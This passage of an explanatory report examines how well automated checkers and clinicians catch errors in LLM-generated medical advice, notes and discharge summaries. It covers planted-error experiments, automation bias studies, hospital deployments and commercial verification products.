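Farrow and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of the 13 error types as criteria. With these, it flagged 91% of the answers with fabricated evidence and only 1% of the original versions of those answers, which looks excellent.

They then replaced the invented studies in 30 of the answers with real ones published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of them as fabricated, sometimes because it treated 2026 as a future date. With older real studies, it flagged eight out of ten. The checker seems to have reacted to the presence of a cited study, whether or not the study existed. The original answers had not shown this because they lacked the added citation, so a test that adds invented studies should use added real ones as a control.

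The same instructions worked much less well for other errors. GPT-4.1 flagged 31% of the dosage errors, 17% of the threshold errors and 2% of the omissions. It often detected an error but misidentified its type. More than half of the answers with a wrong treatment or a missed contraindication triggered a criterion for a different type of error.

### Searching for each claim

Looking claims up on the web caught many errors that the checklists had missed. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs in which the two versions had the same HealthBench score. GPT-4.1 divided each answer into claims, about 32 on average, turned each claim into a Google search and checked whether the results supported it. They excluded omissions because a missing statement can't be looked up.

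The system isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. But it also flagged the corresponding claim in the original answer in 55.3% of the pairs.

The check flagged the false claims considerably more often than the originals, so it did react to errors. But many of the flags would probably have appeared without any planted error. Nobody had verified o3's original answers, so some of the flagged originals may have been wrong. If nearly all the original claims were right, the check's specificity on these claims was only about 45%. At that rate, an answer with 32 correct claims would get around 18 false alarms.

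The gap between false and original claims was widest for fabricated evidence (100% against 54%) and wrong diagnoses (80% against 40%). It was much smaller for thresholds (61% against 53%, on 36 pairs), so searching may not solve the problem checklists have with numbers. The experiment had no version in which GPT-4.1 judged the separate claims without searching, so it can't show how much of the detection came from searching and how much from dividing the answer.

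Zhao and colleagues had far fewer false alarms with a stricter method. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each checked the claims with web search, and a claim counted as an error only if both models labeled it incorrect. Measured against a manual review of 100 answers, the method had a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%.

The difference may arise partly because "unsupported" covers any claim for which a search finds no support, while "incorrect" requires evidence or knowledge against the claim. Requiring two models to agree also removes some false alarms. But the errors were natural rather than planted, so the false negative rate includes only errors that the human reviewers noticed.

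### When "possible" becomes "definite"

Farrow and colleagues also planted errors that only made the wording more certain, a type they call overconfidence. For example, "small trials suggest the drug may reduce pain" would become "the drug reduces pain."

Checklists did not detect these changes better than chance on any of the three benchmarks. GPT-4.1 flagged 15% of the false answers when overconfidence was an explicit criterion. The search-based check flagged 25 of 36 overconfident claims, but also 16 of the 36 original versions. Searching is an awkward way to find this error because the same trials will come up for both versions, so the checker has to judge how strong the evidence is as well as whether it exists.

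The clinicians also found these errors hard to assess. In two thirds of the reviews, they said the added certainty could change the patient's care, but the two reviewers agreed on only three of nine pairs.

A related error extends a finding to people it may not apply to, such as applying a result from patients with severe, treatment-resistant depression to everyone with depression. The search-based check flagged 25 of 36 claims with this error and 23 of the original claims, so it barely distinguished between them.

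All these examples come from general medical advice. A checker may catch lost uncertainty more easily in a discharge summary, where it can compare the wording with the original note. The LLM checker at the Charité made this comparison along with several others, so the study's overall results don't show how well this one worked.

### Detection by type of error

The detection rates in the table come from three experiments with different texts and models, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures for agents' entries come from Ghafouri, and the LLM column there gives the judges' majority verdict. For advice, the source-lookup column gives the results of Farrow and colleagues' search-based check, with the share of original claims it flagged in brackets. The LLM column gives GPT-4.1's results when it had the error type as a criterion and could not search. The last row comes from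 Zhang and Beheshti. A dash means none of the experiments measured that combination.

| Planted error | Where | Rules | Source lookup | LLM checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or low | Agent's entry | 100% | — | 100% |
| Wrong unit | Agent's entry | 30% | — | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | Agent's entry | 0% | — | 100% |
| Value that contradicts the record | Agent's entry | 70% | — | 35% |
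| Order that ignores a laboratory result | Agent's entry | 100% | — | 85% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | Advice | — | 83% (56%) | 31% |
| Wrong threshold | Advice | — | 61% (53%) | 17% |
| Wrong treatment | Advice | — | 97% (61%) | 62% |
| Missed contraindication | Advice | — | 90% (62%) | 57% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Advice | — | 80% (40%) | 27% |
| Extra diagnosis without support | Advice | — | 81% (61%) | 60% |
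| Fabricated evidence | Advice | — | 100% (54%) | 91%, but also 37 of 40 real studies |
| Urgency understated | Advice | — | 69% (62%) | 44% |
| Urgency overstated | Advice | — | 56% (53%) | 86% |
| Lost uncertainty | Advice | — | 69% (44%) | 15% |
| Finding applied too widely | Advice | — | 69% (64%) | 1% |
| Omitted step or warning | Advice | — | — | 2% |
| False statement already in the patient's note | Clinical note | — | — | 43–94%, depending on the model |

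## Clinician studies: trust in checked output and the ability to spot errors

In most of these workflows, the last checker is a clinician who approves the text. Researchers can measure a clinician's sensitivity the same way they measure a program's. A clinician's sensitivity may depend on how the earlier checks are displayed, because a clinician who trusts a text has less reason to search it for errors.

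### A trial that measured trust

In 2026, Adams, Marx and colleagues ran a randomised trial of using atomic fact-checking to present cancer treatment recommendations. This method split each recommendation into separate claims and linked them to clinical guidelines. The trial's 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, or 21 each.

The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. More traditional ways of making a model transparent had effects of 0.25 to 0.50.

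Greater trust is good only if the recommendations clinicians came to trust were correct. The abstract reports overall trust without separating correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so these figures can't show that clinicians became better at telling them apart.

If the display raises trust equally for correct and wrong recommendations, clinicians would trust 66.5% of the wrong ones they see, instead of 26.9%. The check would then have to remove about 60% of the wrong recommendations to keep clinicians from trusting more of them in total. GPT-4o caught only 47% of the errors in Vladika and colleagues' test questions. At that rate, clinicians would trust about 30% more wrong recommendations than without the check.

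They would also trust about two and a half times as many correct ones. That could easily matter more, since ignoring good advice can also harm patients. But clinicians would not be a reliable check on errors the software had missed.

### How many errors clinicians catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the PcMED Project's summary of the study, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

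The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, but only seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unchanged. So for every error, at least four physicians must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count these replies as reviewed.

Specialists did somewhat better in a study by May and colleagues, who planted errors such as wrong chemotherapy regimens in simulated discharge summaries. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports that oncology specialists found 47.8% of the errors on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%, and the smaller open model Gemma 3 27B found 35.6%. The article gives no false-alarm rates, so the comparison is incomplete.

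*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports seeded with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, GPT-4 caught 82.7%, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. The radiologists were proofreading reports, while the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were replying to patients. A spelling mistake is visible in the report itself, but spotting a wrong dose may require checking the patient's record.

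*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Errors by an LLM may be harder to spot, because its invented sentences usually read naturally, while a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

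Some evidence suggests that clinicians also filter drafts in ordinary work. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker for replies to patients. The checker counted 0.69 errors per draft overall and 0.27 per draft among those that clinicians chose to use. Clinicians may have recognised the bad drafts, or used drafts mainly for simple messages, where a model makes fewer errors. Either way, the checker still found about one error for every four drafts they used.

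All these error rates were high. In Biro and colleagues' study, 22% of the drafts were faulty. A clinician who has just approved fifty good drafts in a row may well be worse at detecting errors.

### Automation bias

One reason clinicians miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation, and an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of how large it is.

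Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
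|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could always see the evidence against a wrong suggestion in the image itself. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because right suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so their unaided accuracy would lie between the two columns.

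Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

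The physicians whose advice contained errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. If accuracy on the other three cases was unaffected, it fell by about 28 points on the cases with errors.

This trial also compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Other experiments suggest that they would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below the baseline. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomised 111 students to groups, one of which saw no AI explanations.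 Students who saw misleading explanations were less accurate than that group, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

These experiments involve diagnosis, which is a different task from reviewing a note. A doctor checking the note of a consultation from an hour ago should notice an invented examination more easily than one signing a discharge summary drafted from colleagues' notes, because the first doctor can remember the consultation.

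*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's output wholesale. Researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did about as well as chance. The physicians' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment from the chatbot.

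### Whether a visible check makes readers check less

In principle, a visible check could make clinicians more or less careful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to verify, so a link to the source might encourage clinicians to check it. A "verified" mark might instead convince them that someone has already done so.

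Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found evidence for both effects. They had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a RAG system running on the open model Llama 4 Scout, and the passages it cited. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their original choice.

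Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported its answer.

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
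| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the citations seemed not to support it, so the sources helped them detect bad advice. But when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The study made the physicians rate every passage before they could continue, so they had not skipped the sources. Some passages apparently covered the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians took them as proof. In everyday use, where nobody has to open the links, physicians would check even less.

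Only 48 decisions bear on resistance to wrong advice, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the level of support at random. Physicians who were unsure of their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch answers.

These physicians also missed more right answers by distrusting CORA when it was right than by trusting it when it was wrong. They gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong, but failed to adopt its right answer 61 times when their own was wrong. By these counts, CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so copying all its answers would have beaten the physicians' 82.6%. With a system this accurate, the extra trust seen in Adams and colleagues' trial could improve decisions on average, even though it makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

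Signs of quality can raise trust even in readers who don't understand them. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain (2024) gave physicians a machine-learning tool's predictions for 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians considered the model more reliable after reading about its quality, but were largely unable to describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts trusted answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones.

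The form of the explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning gives an expert a specific step to disagree with. Teng and colleagues' students had less knowledge to test explanations against, and bad explanations misled them.

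A checker could bring no benefit if clinicians stop reading the output it has verified. In a hypothetical example, a checker catches 47% of errors, as GPT-4o did on the guideline test, and a clinician catches 47.8%, as the oncology specialists did. If the clinician reads as carefully as before and is equally good at finding the errors the checker missed, 28% of errors survive both. If a "verified" mark leads the clinician to approve everything unread, 53% survive, compared with 52% for a clinician working without a checker.

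Neither of the two main studies shows which outcome is more likely. Adams and colleagues randomised the display but measured trust, while Chanda and colleagues measured decisions but left the support to the physicians' own judgement. A better test would be to plant errors in a set of drafts, show the "verified" mark to a random half of the clinicians, and count the errors each group caught. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar test for citations, which would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic.

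### Where to aim a clinician's time

If clinicians can't check everything, it seems sensible for them to focus on what software can't check. Once a program has matched a potassium result with the laboratory record, a doctor adds little by looking it up again. The doctor is more useful for judging whether the summary gives the right reason for a treatment or leaves out something the next doctor needs.

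*One note in three* (2026) shows which errors are easier to confirm in notes that three AI scribes wrote from recorded consultations. A review panel confirmed 32.2% of 115 suspected errors in doses or measured values and 24.6% of 395 suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of 1,284 suspected omissions. It also seldom confirmed suspected cases where a note presented a plan as done or a possibility as definite.

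Reviewers can tell from a transcript whether a dose is wrong, but they have to use judgment to decide what belongs in a note or how certain it should sound. Omissions still deserve attention because the panel confirmed 78 of them, compared with 37 wrong doses or values. Physicians also seem inclined towards this kind of judgment. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, they flagged problems with clinical reasoning more often and problems with communication and readability less often.

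Targeted review would save a lot of time if the software raised few false alarms. VeriFact accepted all but three statements in the summary for the man with the infected bile duct. Chung and colleagues' clinicians took two and a half minutes to check each statement. At that pace, checking those three would take about seven minutes, while checking the whole summary would take well over an hour.

Even seven minutes may be too long. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a whole draft note. At about 2.5 minutes per statement, that is enough time to check about two statements. A less specific checker would eliminate the time saving. Farrow and colleagues' web search, for example, could raise about 18 false alarms in one answer, which would take about 45 minutes to clear.

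Checking is much quicker when the reader can stay within one document. The fastest reader in Gertz and colleagues' test took 25.1 seconds per report. Links that open the exact passage in the record could speed up the checking of discharge summaries, though the clinician would then see only the passage the software chose.

The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and their primary care physicians. The AI drafts often introduced errors and unnecessary details or failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, and editing them could take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) is more cautious, reporting extra editing work in some cases.

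Directing review to flagged statements has two further problems. Clinicians often disagree about these statements, as the VeriFact labels showed, so a single reviewer's verdict on them is less dependable. Errors that the software accepted also get no second check. In the apixaban case, a doctor who read only the flagged statements would delete the invented cardiology appointment but approve the old 5 mg dose. To prevent this, the workflow could send the doctor every dose of a high-risk drug, whatever the checker's result, and list the main medical problems from the record beside the draft, making it easier to see that the kidney problem is missing from the draft.

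## What hospitals and products have reported from use

Hospitals use LLMs to write handover notes, summarise records and draft discharge summaries, and some have built checks into the process. Their reports cover real patients and busy staff, which most of the experiments lacked. But hospitals have mostly counted errors in drafts or how often staff edited them, and have rarely compared the same system with and without its checks.

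### Removing the model from a step

Three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University began using an LLM for nursing handovers in October 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the handover document into sections. For each section, ordinary software fetches the relevant data and sends it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, with a prompt written for that section. A nurse then reviews, edits and confirms the complete draft.

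For the vital signs section, the model had to list eight hours of readings from the nursing records in date order. During development and testing, it sometimes added an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Even a correctly calculated average can mislead. For example, readings of 36.8, 37.0 and 39.4 °C average 37.7 °C, which hides the high fever.

The team tightened the prompts to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm every note. They considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they removed the model from this step and had the software display the recorded vital signs directly.

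Having software copy the readings from a database was probably better than adding any check. Even a good check misses some errors and raises some false alarms. Copying software can't invent a reading, so nobody has to look for invented ones. A nurse may still have typed in a wrong temperature, but the model would have passed on that mistake too.

Removing the model from the vital signs section worked because the readings were already structured data, and a database query could do everything the model did with them. The same seems true of several other sections, although the team describes removing the model only from vital signs. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the published prompts.

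| Section | The model's task | Could ordinary software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | List readings in date order | Yes, and it now does |
| Blood glucose | List readings with their times | Yes |
| Laboratory results | Mark values outside the reference range | Yes |
| Pending tests | List names and dates | Yes |
| Radiology reports | Summarise the important findings | No |
| Admission and history | Condense into a paragraph | No |
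| Recommendations | Suggest nursing care for this patient | No |

The recommendations are the hardest part to check. All the prompts forbid inferences, but any recommendation is an inference, so comparing it with the record can't show whether it is right.

Chen and colleagues thought the model was more reliable at summarising radiology and examination reports than at handling vital signs, but they did not measure the difference or publish a hallucination rate for any section.

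Nurses changed about 73% of roughly 327,000 drafts between October and December 2024. The share ranged from 51% to 86% depending on the hospital, shift and month. The logs don't record whether a nurse corrected an error, added something or just rephrased a sentence. The counts may also be slightly off, because one hospital reported the same number of edited drafts in October and November for each of its three shifts.

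Handover documents took about 63 seconds less per patient than in the single month measured beforehand. Staff presumably saved some of that time by typing less, and may have saved some by reading less carefully. The published review times, about one to two minutes per patient, don't show how much each contributed. The model's drafting time is about 13% of the total in every hospital, shift and month, so the drafting and review times appear to be fixed shares of the total rather than separate measurements.

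### Epic's summaries at Mount Sinai

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a summarising tool in Epic's electronic health record, at the seven hospitals of New York's Mount Sinai system. In May 2025, 374 Epic customers were using the company's generative AI, and Epic planned to release IP Insights that summer (Epic, 2025), so the tool's errors could affect many other hospitals.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into atomic facts and looked for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it against physicians' judgements on five more. In the remaining 671, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations.

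That is about seven flagged facts in a typical summary of 60. The figure depends on the detector's accuracy, and physicians had checked its results for only 295 facts, disagreeing with about nine (3%). If the detector was equally reliable on the other summaries, the true rate would lie between 8.7% (if every mistake was a false alarm) and 14.8% (if every mistake was a miss).

Five summaries are very few for a test, and detectors can be much less reliable. In a pilot of another record tool with more than 200 users, an automated judge flagged few errors, but a manual review of some outputs found that the patient's chart supported most of the flagged claims.

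The tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes on average. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but that term may be too harsh because hospital notes often repeat each other. Still, a fact that appears only in the unused notes can't appear in the summary, and the detector doesn't count omissions. The researchers also compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries and found that the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs, so two clinicians who request a summary of the same patient could read different accounts.

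The detector was used to evaluate the tool, so the 11.79% describes the tool's output, not the effect of checking it. An obvious next step would be to run such a detector before clinicians see the summary, but someone would have to deal with the flags. At the pace of Chung and colleagues' clinicians, seven flags would take about 18 minutes.

For now, the main check is the clinician who reads the summary. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. If the detector is roughly right, it is worrying that nearly half would rely on these summaries without much checking, although Yesil Science treats the 45.9% figure as a sign of distrust.

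### A staged workflow at Stanford

In MedAgentBrief, the Stanford workflow that builds a discharge summary note by note, the model reviews the summary for unsupported claims after adding the last progress note. The software then turns the source tags into links.

Grolleau and colleagues compared the workflow with a single prompt on 30 past admissions before using the workflow on current patients. With GPT-4o, the share of key facts that appeared in the summary rose from 48% to 65%, and every other model they tried improved too. This is good evidence that the workflow reduces omissions. It provides little evidence about the checking step, because the comparison changed all the steps at once and the main outcome was whether facts were present.

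The jury of models found that summaries from the single-prompt and multi-step systems still contradicted 10% to 25% of the key facts. One summary said a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban, but left out that the patient had switched to it from another, fondaparinux. The drug was right, but the next doctor would not learn of the switch or ask why it was made.

The hospital then tried the workflow on one ward for ten weeks in 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 physicians received new drafts by email every night and decided whether to use them. They used the drafts for 219 of 384 discharges (57%) and gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two.

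Stanford's 2% and Mount Sinai's 11.79% measure different things. The Stanford figure is a share of whole summaries and excludes inaccuracies. It also depends on what busy physicians noticed and chose to report, whereas the Mount Sinai detector checked every fact. Even if the physicians reported every case, two in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

Most of the feedback was on drafts that physicians used. They commented on 40% of the drafts they used and 7% of those they didn't. If errors were one reason physicians rejected drafts, the rejected drafts contained more errors than the used ones, and the reported error rates are too low.

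Physicians rated 88 of the 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Two investigators immediately reviewed that one and decided it posed no risk, so these ratings depend partly on the reviewer.

epocrates reports that many of the omissions involved events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A check of the draft against the notes would miss both. Ordinary software could help by fetching the results directly and starting a new draft when something changes on the day of discharge. TechTarget adds that some summaries did not fully convey diagnostic uncertainty, which is harder to fix with a rule.

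Physicians greatly overestimated the time they saved. Nearly a third estimated more than 15 minutes per summary, but according to the records, a physician's median time fell by at most 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Two of the seven physicians with earlier data became slower. Physicians who misjudge their own time this badly may also misjudge how many errors they miss.

### Edits and complaints as a measure of errors

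Results from NYU Langone Health in New York suggest that edit counts, which software can collect automatically, can be misleading when used to monitor quality. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports on 100 general medicine admissions, for which physicians revised summaries toward a quality standard. They edited 31.5% of the text when a model had written it and 44.8% when a physician had. The paper interprets this difference as a sign that the model's summaries were better.

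But attending physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the model's drafts than in physicians' summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. An editor may simply have fewer reasons to change a polished draft. The study is more informative than most hospital reports because it compared the model's drafts with physicians' summaries, but it didn't compare different kinds of check.

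Complaints are a poor measure of the error rate because clinicians also complain about other problems. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, clinicians rated 75 of 208 summaries (36%) negatively. Their comments mentioned hallucinations and missing information, but also summaries that were too long or slow to appear.

Comments can still show where a system tends to fail. *Ambient scribe in general practice* describes a tool that writes notes from recorded consultations. GPs had to adjust nearly every summary, and almost all said the tool got the physical examination wrong, probably because doctors do much of the examination without saying what they find. Checking the notes against the recording can't supply those unspoken findings, so the doctor has to enter them, as the GPs in this study did.

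*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed a system's advice in African primary care and found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). Fourteen of these misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. In one, the model read "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Eight misinterpreted a measurement, for example by calling an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal in Nairobi, where the altitude lowers normal values.

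A list of local abbreviations and an altitude-adjusted range might prevent many of these 22 errors. Both are easy to add, but a developer elsewhere would be unlikely to think of them before seeing the system in use. In another 20 cases, the reviewers did not explain clearly enough why they had called the content a hallucination for anyone to design a check.

### Products sold as checks

Companies have also begun to sell checking as a product. In November 2026, the medical calculator company MDCalc launched CrossCover, which sits between clinicians and the AI tools they use. According to *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026), CrossCover removes identifying details from a clinician's question before sending it to the AI tool. A feature called CrossCheck then compares the answer with established medical evidence.

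Yesil doesn't report how many wrong answers CrossCheck catches or how many correct ones it flags by mistake. Comparing answers with general medical evidence also wouldn't catch the outdated dose in the apixaban case.

Removing the patient's details needs to be tested separately, because GPT-4 sometimes made up the redacted words in the emergency summaries studied by Williams and colleagues. CrossCover may avoid this, for example by using clear placeholders, but a buyer should ask whether it does.

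Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, has published a comparison of its dose verification tool with general-purpose models. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that the company's own research found its tool to be better. The comparison doesn't show how many wrong doses a hospital would catch by adding the tool to its existing workflow.

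OpenEvidence, an AI search service for clinicians, has a feature that rates the quality of medical literature using GRADE, a standard framework for judging evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). These ratings could help a reader discount a weak study. But a model can also misquote an excellent trial, and a high grade beside the citation might then make the false statement more convincing.

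In ambient note-taking, a supplier says in its introduction to the consultation-note study by Asgari and colleagues that Tortus now includes the study's safety monitoring in every deployment. The supplier promises real-time safety assurance, but the introduction gives no error rates from those deployments.

Hospitals could run matched pairs of correct and false answers through a product before buying it, instead of waiting for companies to publish better data.

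### Comparisons and outcomes still missing

A hospital can learn a lot without a comparison group. In Taipei, finding a few invented temperatures was enough to justify a new design, and feedback at Stanford showed that drafts went out of date overnight. Such reports can also show whether staff use a tool.

These reports can't show whether a check works. If two of 100 Stanford summaries contained a hallucination, the checking step may have removed many others, or Gemini 2.5 Pro may have made few to begin with. The software already produces a version of each summary before and after the check, so the hospital could save both and have reviewers mark the errors without knowing which is which. This would be fairly cheap, but detecting a drop from 2% to 1% in the share of summaries with a hallucination would take roughly 2,300 summaries in each group. Counting errors for each fact would provide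 more data from each summary.

Comparing results before and after a launch gives weaker evidence, because other things change at the same time. For example, the Stanford physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale during the pilot, but only ten physicians answered the surveys, and their workload may have changed too.

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from September 2026, found that studies reported safety and workload with incompatible denominators and comparison designs. It concluded that the evidence was too varied to support stable conclusions about overall safety or benefit.

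The most important missing number is the error rate in the final text that the clinician signed. Eminovic and colleagues could measure this in their simulation because they scored the final version the agents saved. The Taipei and Stanford reports cover drafts and edits, so they don't show how many hallucinations stayed in the record or how many correct statements editing removed.

Harm to patients is even harder to measure. Stanford's physicians rated the harm an unedited draft might cause, but those ratings don't show whether any patient received a wrong dose or missed a test. Serious harm from a single false statement is presumably rare, so a ten-week pilot on one ward would probably miss it. A false entry may also not cause harm until months later.

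Hospitals will also have to repeat their measurements when they change models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both several generations old. A newer model may make fewer errors, but it may also make different ones that the existing checks don't catch.
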